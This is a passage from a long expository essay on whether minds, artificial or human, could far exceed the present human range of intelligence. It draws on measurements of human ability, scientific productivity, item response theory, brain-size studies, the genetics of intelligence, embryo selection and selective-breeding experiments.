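His better reply is that people could not use their gains to redesign their own brains. Farming, science and computers made humanity far more powerful, but none of them let people enlarge their brains, speed up their neurons or rewrite the brain's basic methods. An AI could use its gains to improve its own hardware and software, which is a reason to expect further improvement that doesn't depend on the comparison with chimpanzees. But if language explains most of the gap between chimpanzees and humans, that gap is still poor evidence of how much a better individual mind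 would achieve.

Even if culture explains nearly all of the human advantage, the one-time gain from it may also be incomplete. People pass on knowledge slowly and lose much of it. A surgeon's training takes well over a decade, and the resulting skill is lost when the surgeon dies. In the model, exact copying between machines would raise the share of knowledge passed on to 100 per cent, and the stock of techniques would then grow without levelling off.

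### Can people already understand everything?

In a stronger version of the argument, people have crossed the only threshold there is. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch calls people "universal explainers", who can in principle understand anything that any mind could. The novelist Greg Egan's fiction includes a similar idea, the "General Intelligence Theorem". The argument resembles the result in computer science that any general-purpose computer can run any program that another can, if it has enough memory and time. A person with a pencil and unlimited paper can follow any program too. On this view, a machine might think faster than people or remember more, but it could not have ideas that people could never understand.

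The argument depends mostly on the condition about memory and time. If a machine performs 10^15 operations in one second, a person doing one operation a second without sleeping would need about 32 million years to reproduce them. A person who followed the steps of a program that designs good medicines also would not necessarily learn why the medicines work, just as a clerk can copy out a Russian novel without learning Russian.

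Deutsch could answer that understanding does not require repeating every step, because good theories are short. Newton's laws fit on a page and explain the motion of planets. This is a strong point about discoveries with short explanations, and it gives some reason to hope that machines could teach people much of what they find. But nobody has shown that every important truth has an explanation of manageable length. Someone who read 250 words a minute for ten hours a day would get through about 3.3 billion words in 60 years. If the shortest explanation of something were longer than that, no unaided person could take it in.

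Even if Deutsch is right about what people could eventually understand, his argument does not limit how far a mind could surpass ours, because it allows people unlimited time. Yudkowsky's case depends on how much more a mind could do with more computing power, greater speed and better methods, and Deutsch's view is compatible with very large gains from all three. A mind that could solve in an afternoon a problem that would take a person a thousand years would have a decisive advantage.

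## Measurements of how widely human ability varies

The argument for headroom depends on people differing widely in ability. IQ scores can't show whether they do, because test publishers set the spread of scores. On other measures, the differences range from a factor of two or three for most basic capacities to a factor of fifty for the number of scientific papers written.

### Basic capacities

David Wechsler, the psychologist who later devised some of the best-known IQ tests, gathered about ninety sets of measurements for his book *The Range of Human Capacities* (1935). Some were physical, such as the heights of 96,239 American soldiers, and others were mental. In each case he took the 2nd and the 999th person in every 1,000, which left out any freak result at either end, and divided the higher figure by the lower. Stephenson (1936), in a review also called *The Range of Human Capacities*,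 gave these examples:

| Measure | 999th person divided by 2nd |
|---|---|
| Body temperature | 1.04 |
| Height | 1.28 |
| Pulse rate | 1.86 |
| High jump | 2.02 |
| IQ | 2.30 |
| Body weight | 2.44 |
| Card sorting | 2.50 |
| Learning in a substitution test | 3.81 |

Wechsler concluded that people differ much less than they usually suppose. He thought that a genius had only slightly more capacity than a superior person, but that this slight difference led to vast differences in what they produced.

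A ratio is meaningful only if the scale has a true zero. Height has one, so the ratio of 1.28 is meaningful. In Celsius, which has no true zero, a body temperature of 37.5 degrees is 1.04 times one of 36 degrees, but in kelvin the ratio is 1.005. IQ has no true zero either. On a modern test, the 2nd and 999th people would score about 57 and 143, a ratio of 2.5. If publishers had chosen an average of 500 and an SD of 100, the same two people would score about 210 and 790, a ratio of 3.8.

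Stephenson made a similar objection, accepting Wechsler's narrow ranges for the body but not for the mind. Each year about 400 students took an intelligence test to enter University College London, and their scores ran from about 50 to 400, a ratio of eight. He thought the ratio could reach the hundreds in a wider mix of people.

Wechsler took his idea of a capacity from volumes, such as the space inside a skull or the air a pair of lungs can hold. The psychologist Eric Turkheimer disagrees with how Wechsler applied this idea to intelligence (*David Wechsler on cognitive capacity*, Genetics and Human Agency). Lung capacity can be measured in litres, but nobody has found a similar unit for intelligence.

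A few mental abilities can be measured in natural units. Most adults can repeat between five and nine random digits after hearing them once, which is less than a twofold range. But in 1980 Anders Ericsson, William Chase and Steve Faloon reported that a student with an ordinary memory could repeat 79 digits after about 230 hours of practice. He had learned to group the digits into running times and other meaningful numbers, and his memory for letters did not improve.

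### Scientific output

The range looks far wider when researchers count what people produce. Shockley (1957), in *On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories*, found that some scientists published at least fifty times as fast as others. Shockley later became notorious for promoting eugenics, but other researchers have confirmed that scientific output is very uneven.

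Alfred Lotka had found a similar pattern in 1926, using an index of chemistry papers and a history of physics. According to *Lotka's Inverse Square Law of Scientific Productivity* (2016), about 60 per cent of authors in such a list produce only one paper. The number with two papers is about a quarter of the number with one, the number with three is about a ninth, and so on. Lotka credited only the senior author of a joint paper, so his counts missed many people's contributions.

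Shockley thought that output followed a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of output has a bell curve. Each step up this distribution multiplies output by the same factor, rather than adding the same amount as on an ordinary bell curve. Lotka's rule is a power law, which allows even more extreme results at the top. 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity* (2021) warns that the two are hard to tell apart. *Causal asymmetry suggests productivity underlies scientific collaboration* (2026) finds that a log-normal curve fits researchers' total publications much better than a power law.

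Paper counts are an imperfect measure of what a scientist achieves. The head of a large laboratory may put their name on dozens of papers a year, while someone else spends a year on one important proof.

### How modest advantages multiply

Shockley suggested that publishing a paper requires success at several steps. *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot*, a blog post by an ecologist, lists eight, including finding a good problem, recognising a worthwhile result, writing it up adequately and persisting after criticism. A researcher who fails at any step publishes nothing, so the chances of success multiply. Someone 50 per cent better than a colleague at all eight would publish about 26 times as much (1.5^8). Someone 25 per cent above average at every step would publish about 60 times as much as someone 25 per cent below.

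This could explain how Wechsler and Shockley found such different ranges. Suppose that each of eight abilities varies two- or threefold between the 2nd and the 999th person in 1,000, much as Wechsler found, and that each has a log-normal distribution. The range of their product depends on whether the same people tend to be good at all of them:

| Range of each ability | Range of the product if the abilities are unrelated | If they correlate at 0.3 | If they go together perfectly |
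|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 7 times | 32 times | 256 times |
| 3 times | 22 times | 240 times | 6,561 times |

(For a range of *r*, the entries are *r* to the power √8, √24.8 and 8.) So one person can produce fifty times as much as another without thinking fifty times better.

A wide range in researchers' output doesn't show that there is room above the best people, because a chance of success can't exceed 100 per cent. Suppose that each project has eight hurdles, and that one researcher clears each hurdle 60 per cent of the time and another 90 per cent. The first completes 1.7 per cent of the projects they start and the second completes 43 per cent, about 26 times as many. A perfect researcher who started the same number of projects would complete only 2.3 times as many as the second, so almost all of the range lies below the best person. A machine could still do much better by starting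 more projects or choosing more important ones.

Zener (1970) included a limit of this kind in a theory of success that treats achievement as a product of factors, each with a maximum. Zener reported that this version fitted the publication records of 1,539 clinical chemists better than either a log-normal curve or a power law. The gwern.net page *Leaky Pipelines* makes the related point that once several steps work well, the remaining one becomes a severe bottleneck. A machine that excelled at generating ideas might still have to wait for experiments.

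Readers of the ecologist's post suggested another explanation for uneven output. Early success brings a scientist money and students, which lead to further successes, so two equally able people can end up with very different output. The results of the 2026 analysis of publications were also consistent with this explanation. Since both explanations predict similar curves, the shape of the curve can't show how much of the difference comes from ability.

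### Putting people and questions on one scale

Item response theory measures ability from answers to individual questions instead of from a rank. Its simplest version, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960, gives each person an ability *θ* and each question a difficulty *b*. The chance of a correct answer is 1/(1 + e^−(*θ* − *b*)), which is 50 per cent when ability equals difficulty. Software finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit everyone's right and wrong answers. The method can compare people who took different tests if the tests share some questions.

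| | Person with ability 1 | Person with ability 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Question with difficulty 0 | 73 per cent | 88 per cent |
| Question with difficulty 4 | 5 per cent | 12 per cent |

These two people's chances of success differ by 15 percentage points on the easy question and 7 on the hard one. But the more able person's odds of success are 2.7 times the other's on both questions, and Rasch's model defines a one-unit difference in ability by this constant ratio.

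Chess ratings use essentially the same formula, with opponents in place of questions. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* puts beginners at an Elo rating of about 800 and the world champion at about 2800. Every 400 points multiply the odds by ten, so the champion should be about 100,000 times as likely to win as to lose against a beginner. This figure is inferred from a chain of players who each face opponents closer to their own level, and nobody has checked it by having champions play beginners.

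This gives a better unit of ability than an IQ score does, because the odds have a fixed meaning and don't depend on anyone's rank. A person and a machine can go on the same scale if they answer the same questions. But the unit isn't absolute, because the choice of scale is still partly a convention. If we replace each ability by its exponential, abilities of 0, 1 and 2 become 1, 2.7 and 7.4, so two equal gaps become gaps of 1.7 and 4.7. A slightly different formula then predicts exactly the same chance for every answer, so no set of answers could show which scale is right.

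Many tests use a more flexible model, in which some questions separate able people from less able ones more sharply than others. Analysts who use this model usually set the spread of ability to one, so their results can't show how widely ability varies. If someone gets every question right, any version of the model can place them only somewhere above the hardest question.

The same difficulty affects arguments about whether intelligence is a sum of small influences or a product of them. *How many OOMs of compute span the human range* (tickybob, 2025) takes the bell curve of test results as evidence for a sum. A commenter, Mo Putera, replied that test publishers adjust the scores to produce that curve.

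### From the village idiot to Einstein

In *My Childhood Role Model*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky complains that people imagine intelligence as a line with a "village idiot" at one end and Einstein at the other. He draws a longer line that runs from a mouse to a chimpanzee, then to the idiot and Einstein almost together, with a vast space beyond them. He places them there because the two men's brains are nearly the same, with the same parts in the same places, whereas a chimpanzee's brain differs much more from both. When he showed the drawing at a conference in 2006, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter objected that Einstein should be far to the right.

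Katja Grace's research group, AI Impacts, sides with Hofstadter on performance. In one year of the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100, even though all of them were keen enough on mathematics to enter. On most tasks, some people fail completely and others are spread across the whole range above that. Chess programs also took decades to improve from the level of a weak player to that of a champion, which would be surprising if the two levels were almost the same.

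Scott Alexander, who had found Yudkowsky's argument convincing, tried to reconcile it with this evidence in Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017). One of his ideas is that the brain evolved for other purposes and might play chess only through a clumsy workaround, and that good players might be those who can use more of its real power. He compares this to a girl whose parents have locked her powerful computer so that it runs only the building game Minecraft. She can make a calculator out of Minecraft blocks, but it will be extremely slow. Alexander himself objects that driving depends on seeing and moving, which brains did evolve to do, yet self-driving cars at the time had spent years between the worst human drivers and the best.

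He also considers whether machines are far better than people at some parts of a task and far worse at others, so that their average falls within the human range. He thinks this happens, but finds it surprising that the average should fall there so often.

Alexander's boldest suggestion is that the human range is enormous. On an imaginary scale of intelligence for all animals, a mouse might score 10, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. The village idiot would be far above any chimpanzee but much closer to a mouse than to Einstein. As weak support, he mentions a sample of 46 men whose brains ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres. That difference of 450 is not much less than the 550 between the smallest of their brains and a large chimpanzee's. But brain volume is a poor guide to differences in ability between people.

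How far apart these minds appear depends largely on the choice of tasks. At chess or algebra, the idiot and the mouse both score close to zero and Einstein is far ahead. All three might do well at finding their way through a maze. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues more generally against ranking minds on a single line, since excelling at one kind of task does not guarantee ability at others.

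Matthew Barnett, in *Two explanations for variation in human abilities*, thinks people in this dispute confuse learning ability with competence. The chess champion Magnus Carlsen would beat him easily, but Carlsen has played for hours a day since he was five and Barnett has hardly played at all. The student who learned to repeat 79 digits shows how much practice can do. Barnett also says that people with the same background and motivation learn at similar rates. This is doubtful, because tests of general ability predict how well people do in job training. In 1998 Frank Schmidt and John Hunter estimated the correlation between test scores and training performance at 0.56, although some later researchers think the statistical corrections behind such estimates made them too high.

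Barnett compares the remaining differences in ability to those between identical machines that each have a different broken part. Some machines stop, some slow down and some work as before. The idea comes from Grace, who points out that a machine often gets worse when a random part breaks but rarely improves when one is added at random. If this is why people differ, the most able are those with the least damage, and we can learn little from the differences between people about how to build a better brain.

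Human brains are alike in design, as Yudkowsky says, but unequal in performance, as Grace says. But the same is true of Grace's broken machines, and repairing one of those could not make it work better than new.

### Brain volume and the case of von Neumann

People with larger brains score slightly higher on intelligence tests, on average. *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations* (Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues, 2022) combined 86 studies of more than 26,000 people and found a correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and IQ. Other reasonable ways of combining the data mostly gave correlations in the mid-0.20s. *Are Bigger Brains Smarter?* (Gideon Nave and colleagues, 2019) used an analysis planned in advance to avoid selective reporting. It found a correlation of 0.19 between brain volume and scores on a short reasoning test among 13,608 British adults, after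 adjusting for height, social background and other factors.

A correlation of 0.24 means volume accounts for about 6 per cent of the variation in scores. Brain volume has an SD of about 10 per cent, so if two people's brains differ by that much, we should expect their scores to differ by 3.6 points. Likewise, we should expect people with an IQ of 145 to have brains only about 7 per cent larger than average.

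Yudkowsky cited a correlation of 0.3 between brain size and test scores, but noted that poor nutrition or illness in childhood might reduce both. James Lee and colleagues (2019), in *The causal influence of brain size on human intelligence*, tested this by comparing siblings, who usually share a home and a family income. The sibling with the larger brain still tended to score higher. After they corrected for measurement error, the correlation within families was 0.18 in a sample of 1,022 people, and a larger sample gave 0.19 for head circumference. This makes a small causal effect of brain size likely but not certain, since siblings can have different illnesses.

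Yudkowsky argues that something other than brain size can greatly increase scientific productivity. His example is John von Neumann, who produced far more than twice as much science as an average person of his time, apparently without a brain even twice as large. Measured brain weights are consistent with this. Einstein's brain weighed 1,230 grams, slightly less than the average man's. The novelist Ivan Turgenev's weighed about 2,000 grams, while that of Anatole France, who won the Nobel Prize in Literature, weighed only about 1,000.

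The inference is sound, but the other factors need not be better ways of thinking. Von Neumann had private tutors as a child and worked on computers and nuclear weapons when both fields were new. His output, like that of Shockley's scientists, was also the product of several abilities multiplied together, so it could have been many times the average without any one of them being extraordinary. If his advantage came from having unusually few damaging gene variants, he may have been close to the best that a human brain can do.

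We also can't infer much from von Neumann about what a much larger brain could achieve. The correlations come from people whose brains mostly differ in size by less than 30 per cent, and nobody knows whether the same slope would continue if brains doubled in size. But his abilities do show that the average human brain is well below the biological limit, because his brain did so much better with roughly the usual size and design.

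### Does ability keep paying at the top?

If people had nearly reached the task ceiling in science or business, the most able should achieve hardly more than the very able. The best-known test of this is the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which the psychologist Julian Stanley began in 1971. Stanley gave children of 12 or 13 the mathematics part of the SAT, an American test for university applicants several years older. The mathematics part was hard enough to distinguish between children who would all have got nearly full marks on a test for their own age.

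Gregory Park, David Lubinski and Camilla Benbow (2008) followed 1,586 of these children, all in the top 1 per cent, for more than 25 years. Those who scored higher at 13 were more likely to have a patent or a scientific publication, even among those with the same level of degree. Matthew Makel and colleagues (2016), in *When Lightning Strikes Twice*, studied 259 people from a similar programme who had been in the top one in 10,000. By the age of 40, 37 per cent had doctorates, compared with about 2 per cent of American adults, and 9 per cent held patents.

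Higher ability therefore seems to keep bringing benefits well into the top 1 per cent. Part of the benefit may come from the test score itself, since high scorers could join special courses and probably found it easier to enter leading universities. The studies also mostly record whether someone reached a milestone, so it is hard to tell whether each further increase in ability adds more or less than the last.

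Earnings seem to show the opposite. In *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (2023), Marc Keuschnigg, Arnout van de Rijt and Thijs Bol compared the wages of 59,000 Swedish men with their scores on a compulsory military test. Average ability rose steeply with wages up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at one standard deviation above the mean. The top 1 per cent of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them.

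This result is easy to misread because it gives the average ability of people at each wage, not the average wage of people at each ability. Suppose 100 of 1,000 workers are very able and earn 60 units each, while the rest earn 40. If one in every 100 workers at each level of ability also gets an extra 100 units from luck or family connections, only one of the ten top earners is very able, while all of the next 99 are. Average ability then falls sharply at the top, even though being very able still adds 20 units to a worker's pay. The Swedish data are good evidence that ability does not explain the very highest wages, but they don't show that more ability stops raising pay. Wages can also be a poor measure of achievement, since a mathematician may earn much less than a banker.

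François Chollet argued in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017) that people's surroundings limit what they achieve more than their IQ does. A very intelligent person who grew up 10,000 years ago could not have discovered relativity, and most people alive today with exceptional IQs have achieved nothing remarkable. The physicist Richard Feynman and the biologist James Watson reportedly had IQs in the 120s, as many ordinary scientists do. Chollet concluded that a brain far better than ours would not by itself achieve far more, because what people achieve depends mostly on civilisation.

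The examples are weaker evidence than they look because there are so many more people in the lower range. On the bell curve, about 190 times as many people have IQs between 120 and 135 as have IQs above 150. Even if each person in the higher group were 50 times as likely to make a great discovery, the lower group would make nearly four times as many discoveries. Scores are also unreliable for individuals. Lewis Terman had the young Shockley tested for his study of gifted Californian children and turned him down because his score was too low.

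Surroundings matter a great deal, as Chollet argues, but they may multiply the effect of ability instead of replacing it. Srinivasa Ramanujan was an accounts clerk in Madras who filled notebooks with original mathematics that hardly anyone around him could judge. In 1914 G. H. Hardy brought him to Cambridge, where he published much of his best-known work. Other mathematicians had spent years at Cambridge with the same libraries and colleagues without finding those results.

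## Genetic studies and selection experiments

How far intelligence could rise above the present human range depends partly on why people differ in it. If they differ mainly in how many damaged genes they carry, the least intelligent people show how severely such damage can impair a human brain, and the most intelligent may be those with little of it. If people differ mainly in their mixture of healthy variants, a better mixture than anyone has ever had might produce a much more intelligent person. Genetic studies can partly distinguish between these explanations, and breeders have tested how far selection can change other traits.

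### Fewer faults or a better design

Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, extends the comparison between people and broken machines to a yard full of rocket cars that look alike, though some reach hundreds of miles an hour and others barely move. A rocket car with a broken fuel tank already contains almost all the design work of a fast one, so repairing it might take an afternoon. Getting from the first crude car to a rocket car might take two centuries. Someone who builds a car from scratch and gets it to two miles an hour, about as fast as the slowest rocket cars, would therefore be wrong to conclude that it will soon catch up with the fastest.

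The most able people may have brains of the same design as everyone else's, but better built. Grace was answering the claim that AI would pass through the whole human range almost at once because human brains are so alike.

Damaging mutations would make people differ in ability even if the brain's design were very hard to improve. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the average child has two new harmful mutations, and that each harmful variant lowers its carrier's expected number of children by 1 per cent. Harmful variants build up until the average person carries 200. Selection then removes 1 per cent of them in each generation, or two per person, which matches the number arriving. Some people will carry more than 200 and some fewer, so they will differ in ability if the variants affect the brain. Mutation load is the geneticists' term for the harm from variants that selection has not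 yet removed.

This is a strong objection to inferring from human differences that better designs are easy to find, but a weaker one to the claim that intelligence can go well beyond the human level. When a commenter raised this point, Grace agreed that AI far beyond human abilities is likely, though she didn't see how the similarity of human brains supported this. Another commenter suggested that the range a design allows may be wider than the range among living people.

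If people carry 200 harmful variants on average, the chance of carrying none is about one in 10^87. The luckiest of eight billion people would still carry about 117. Someone with none would therefore be more intelligent than any living person, even if these variants were the only reason people differ in intelligence. Observing living people would not show how intelligent a human without them could be.

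The result depends on how many harmful variants people carry. If the average were only 20, about 16 people in the world would carry none, and they would already have the best genome possible under these assumptions.

### The distance to the best genome

People inherit two copies of most of their genome, one from each parent. Suppose 5,000 sites affect intelligence, and each has a helpful and an unhelpful version that are equally common. If every helpful copy adds the same amount, a person's genetic ability is like the number of heads in 10,000 coin tosses. The average is 5,000 helpful copies and the SD is 50, so someone with all 10,000 would be 100 SDs above average. With *N* sites, the distance is √(2*N*) SDs.

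The distance is shorter if the unhelpful versions are rare, because the average person then has fewer to replace:

| Sites | Frequency of the unhelpful version | Unhelpful copies in an average person | SD, in copies | Gain from replacing them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 50 per cent | 5,000 | 50 | 100 SDs |
| 10,000 | 10 per cent | 2,000 | 42 | 47 SDs |
| 10,000 | 1 per cent | 200 | 14 | 14 SDs |
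| 10,000 | 0.1 per cent | 20 | 4.5 | 4.5 SDs |

(For frequency *p*, the average is 2*Np* copies and the SD is √(2*Np*(1 − *p*)). The gain is the first divided by the second.)

These gains are in SDs of genetic ability. If genes account for half of the variation between people, and upbringing, illness and chance account for the rest, a gain of 100 genetic SDs is about 71 SDs on the ordinary scale (100 × √0.5). A gain of 14 genetic SDs is about 10 on that scale, which would still put someone far above anyone who has ever lived.

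The best-known estimate of this kind comes from *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits* (2014) by the physicist Stephen Hsu, who later co-founded a company that tests embryos. Hsu estimated that roughly 10,000 variants affect intelligence and that the possible gain is about 100 SDs. He thought that John von Neumann might have been 6 SDs above average, and that existing variants could be combined to make someone as far beyond von Neumann as von Neumann was beyond an ordinary person.

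Hsu's figure of 100 is the square root of 10,000, a shortcut that ignores how common each version is. His own data suggest a smaller figure. He compared the genomes of several thousand people and estimated that a one-SD difference in ability corresponds to about 40 unhelpful copies. If those versions are uncommon, an SD of 40 copies implies an average of about 1,600 (40 squared), so replacing them all would gain 40 SDs. The estimate of 40 is itself doubtful, because it was smaller than the random noise in the comparison, which was 50 to 100 copies. Hsu used it mainly to conclude that the number of variants is not much larger than 10,000.

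### Why the arithmetic is not a prediction

Height shows how this reasoning can go wrong. Hsu also estimated about 40 copies per SD for height, which would allow a gain of 40 SDs. An SD of height is about 7 centimetres, so a person with that gain would be 2.8 metres taller than average, or 7 metres taller by the shortcut. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record, was 2.72 metres tall, about 14 SDs above average, and he needed leg braces to walk. A person's body would fail long before they had every variant that increases height.

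The calculation also assumes that the effects of genetic variants keep adding up. Hsu gives two reasons why they nearly do among living people. If an unhelpful variant has a frequency of 10 per cent, only one person in 100 has two copies of it, so most differences between people come from single copies. Combinations in which one variant changes the effect of another are rarer still. Sexual reproduction also breaks them up in every generation, so selection works mainly on variants that help by themselves.

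These are good reasons to expect a straight line to fit people alive now, but the line need not continue. Suppose someone predicted to be *x* SDs above average is actually only 20 × (1 − e^(−*x*/20)) SDs above it. A predicted 3 SDs would really be 2.8, a difference that would be hard to detect, especially since test publishers adjust their scores to fit a bell curve. A predicted 100 SDs would really be 19.9. *The distance between genotype and human intelligence is long* objects more generally that adding up the effects of variants can't capture the nonlinear biology through which they act.

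Genetic variants that raise intelligence can also have side effects, such as weaker immunity or lower fertility, and a genome chosen only for intelligence could accumulate thousands of these effects. The resulting brain would also face the limits on wiring, heat and signal speed that apply to any brain made of neurons.

Given the arithmetic, a shortage of genetic variation is probably not what keeps people within their present range. If there is a limit just above the most able people, it must come from interactions, side effects or physics.

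### What people's genomes show

Studies of twins and siblings attribute about 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in general intelligence to genetic differences (van den Berg, Malawsky and colleagues, 2026, *Imputation of fluid intelligence scores reduces ascertainment bias and increases power*). This share, called heritability, is specific to a population and would be lower in one where some children were starved or kept out of school.

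Van den Berg and colleagues searched for the genetic variants responsible for differences in intelligence among 490,700 people, in the largest such study so far. They found 620 places in the genome where a common variant goes with slightly higher or lower scores. Many of the participants had never taken the test, so the researchers estimated their scores from 82 other facts about them. In a check on people who had taken it, the estimates correlated with the real scores at 0.46.

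Common variants explained 16 to 23 per cent of the variation, depending on which scores the researchers used. Some of this could reflect family circumstances, since parents who pass on helpful variants may also provide more books or a better school. Comparing children with their own parents avoids this problem, because a child inherits one of each parent's two copies of a gene at random. For scores from participants' first visit, this method gave an imprecise estimate of 21 per cent, with a standard error of 9 percentage points, compared with 23 per cent in the whole population.

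In 2022 researchers found that variants that raised scores in the people who inherited them seemed to go with lower scores in children whose parents carried them but did not pass them on. Van den Berg and colleagues found the same pattern (a correlation of −0.54) among people tested at their first visit. The correlation weakened to −0.28 when they added people who took the test later, and was no longer distinguishable from zero once they included the estimated scores. Much of the pattern was probably due to who had taken the test.

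Rare variants provide the clearest evidence of damage. Van den Berg and colleagues identified 26 genes in which rare variants affected scores, and the variants lowered scores in all 26. Such a variant typically lowers a score by about a quarter of an SD to one SD, or 4 to 15 IQ points. However, they were looking at variants that disable or damage a protein, so they were unlikely to find many improvements. *Analysis of rare coding variants in schizophrenia-associated genes and generalised cognition* (Fenner, Holmans and colleagues, 2026) also found lower general ability among carriers of such variants, in a sample of 76,783 people without schizophrenia.

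Rare, damaging genetic variants do a lot of harm to a few people but explain little of the difference in intelligence between most people. Malawsky, Koko and colleagues (2026), in *Common and rare genetic variant associations with cognitive performance across development*, cite an estimate that rare variants in the protein-coding part of the genome explain 1 per cent of the variation among adults. In their own study of 6,495 British children, damaging rare variants in this part of the genome explained 1.4 per cent of the variation at age four. At that age, the effect of the most harmful kind was 3.9 times as large near the bottom of the IQ range as near the top. By age 16, the effect no longer differed clearly between the two ends of the range.

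Most rare variants lie outside the protein-coding part of the genome. *Estimation and mapping of the missing heritability of human phenotypes* (Wainschtein, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore used the whole genomes of 347,630 people. Genetic variants explained 33 per cent of the variation in scores on a short reasoning test. The heritability estimated from relatives in the same database was 41 per cent, but the difference could be due to chance. The test has only 13 or 14 questions, and people's scores on two occasions correlate at only about 0.6. Allowing for this measurement error, the variants might explain about 55 per cent of the variation in underlying ability (0.33/0.6).

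Across the 34 traits in the study, variants with a frequency below 1 per cent contributed an average of about 22 per cent of the genetic effect. They contributed 43 per cent for years of education, which is related to intelligence, so common variants probably explain more than half of the genetic differences in intelligence too.

This is evidence against the simplest version of Grace's hypothesis, in which people differ mainly because of rare faults. But common variants can also be mildly harmful if selection is too weak to remove them, and Hsu found signs that the less common version of a variant tends to lower ability. Intelligence depends on thousands of variants, many of them common, so the average person must carry far more than 20 unhelpful copies. It is therefore very unlikely that anyone alive has the best possible genome for intelligence.

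### How well genes predict intelligence

Geneticists predict a person's intelligence by adding up the estimated effects of all their genetic variants. Lin and Plomin (2025), in *Charting the cognitive development of children using adult ‘polygenic g scores’*, tested such a predictor on 10,000 white British children. It explained almost none of the variation in infancy, 12 per cent by early adulthood, and 15 per cent of the variation in a measure that combined tests from different ages.

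A predictor that explains 12 per cent of the variation in IQ scores is useful for research but predicts an individual's score poorly. Among people with the same prediction, scores would still have a standard deviation of 14.1 points, compared with 15 in the whole population. A typical genetic variant explains only 0.01 to 0.02 per cent of the variation. For a variant with a frequency of 50 per cent, that is a difference of 0.2 to 0.3 IQ points per copy.

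Prediction may be worse still for exceptional people. In *Distinct genetic architecture in the tails of complex traits*, Souaiaia, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether the common variants of people in the top and bottom 1 per cent for a trait were as far from average as a straight-line relationship would predict. They studied 74 traits, mostly blood and body measurements but also some mental ones. In 68 traits, people at one or both extremes departed from the line, usually because their common variants were closer to average than expected. Souaiaia and colleagues attribute this mainly to rare variants with large effects.

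This means that a predictor based on common variants may fail to explain why the most able people are so able, and we would learn most from their genomes about what lies just above the human range. It doesn't show that genetic effects stop adding up, because the effects of rare variants can also add up.

### Choosing among embryos

Parents who use in vitro fertilisation often have several embryos, and a laboratory can predict the intelligence of each from its genes. In *Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement*, Shulman and Bostrom (2014) estimated that choosing the embryo with the highest predicted intelligence would raise IQ by an average of 4.2 points with two embryos, 11.5 with ten and 18.8 with 100. They expected the effects on society over the next 50 years to be significant but probably not drastic.

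Later estimates are lower, mainly because they assume less accurate predictors. Embryos from the same parents have only about half the genetic variance of the whole population. If a predictor explains a share *v* of the variation in IQ, the predicted scores of embryos have an SD of 15 × √(*v*/2) points. The best of ten draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 SDs above the mean, and this gives the middle column:

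| Variation explained | Best of 2 | Best of 10 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.9 per cent | 1.3 points | 3.6 points | 5.9 points |
| 14 per cent | 2.2 points | 6.1 points | 10.0 points |
| 33 per cent | 3.4 points | 9.4 points | 15.3 points |
| 50 per cent | 4.2 points | 11.5 points | 18.8 points |

Shulman and Bostrom's figures match the last row. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, on the website gwern.net, used data from 2016 and 2017 to estimate an upper limit of 33 per cent. In *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, the geneticist Sasha Gusev took 14 per cent as the limit, from a large study of siblings, and 4.9 per cent for the predictors then available. Gusev notes that the same person's score typically changes by 8 points between two tests a month apart, which is more than the 6 points he expects from choosing the best of ten embryos.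 Even ten healthy embryos is an optimistic number to have available.

In *Precautions for polygenic embryo selection*, Ishii (2026) reports that parents can already pay companies to help them choose embryos deemed "intelligent", despite substantial uncertainty about the results. Ishii wants professional bodies to warn parents, and wants governments to consider a ban. All the figures above come from calculations, because nobody has yet measured the gain in children chosen this way.

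A single round of selection can only pick from the combinations that two parents produce, so small gains are weak evidence about the biological ceiling. Shulman and Bostrom also considered repeating selection in a laboratory, by turning cells from the best embryos into eggs and sperm and combining these to make new embryos. They thought ten rounds might raise IQ by up to 130 points, though diminishing returns would probably reduce this. Biologists have bred mice from eggs and sperm grown this way, but nobody has reported a human birth. If the process ever worked in humans, it would be the first direct test of whether genetic effects still add up well beyond the human range.

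### Breeding far outside the original range

Plant and animal breeders have already run such tests on other traits. In 1896 researchers at the University of Illinois began selecting maize for the amount of oil in its kernels. Every generation, they replanted the oiliest kernels in one line and the least oily in another. The geneticist James Crow, whom Hsu quotes, reports that after more than 100 generations the two lines differed by about 32 times the original standard deviation, and the oil content of the high-oil line was still rising. It had gone from about 5 per cent to about 20, far beyond any plant in the original crop. The low-oil line had much less room to change, since oil content can't fall below zero.

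Chickens have changed about as much. In 2014 Martin Zuidhof and colleagues raised three strains of meat chicken on the same feed. At eight weeks, birds from a strain that breeders had not selected since 1957 weighed 0.9 kilograms on average, compared with 1.8 kilograms for a 1978 strain and 4.2 for a commercial strain from 2005. If the 1957 birds' weights had an SD of about 10 per cent of their average, breeders had moved the average by more than 30 SDs in under 50 years. But fast-growing chickens are prone to lameness and heart failure, and farmers have to ration the food of breeding birds to keep them healthy.

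These experiments show that organisms can gain dozens of standard deviations in a trait, and that the best individual in a large population can be far from the limit. Selection produces these gains by combining helpful variants scattered among many ancestors, along with some new mutations. The same could be true of human intelligence, since it also depends on many variants of small effect.

But some traits reach their limits sooner. A wild hen lays about one egg a month, according to Hsu, and a farm hen lays almost one a day. An egg takes about 25 hours to form, so there is little room for further increase. Racehorses may be a closer comparison with intelligence, because speed depends on the heart, lungs, muscles and bones working well together. In 2008 the biologist Mark Denny found that winning speeds in major American races had levelled off decades earlier, despite intense breeding. Patrick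 Sharman and Alastair Wilson (2015) found that British horses were still getting faster, especially over short distances, so it is uncertain whether racehorses have reached their limit.

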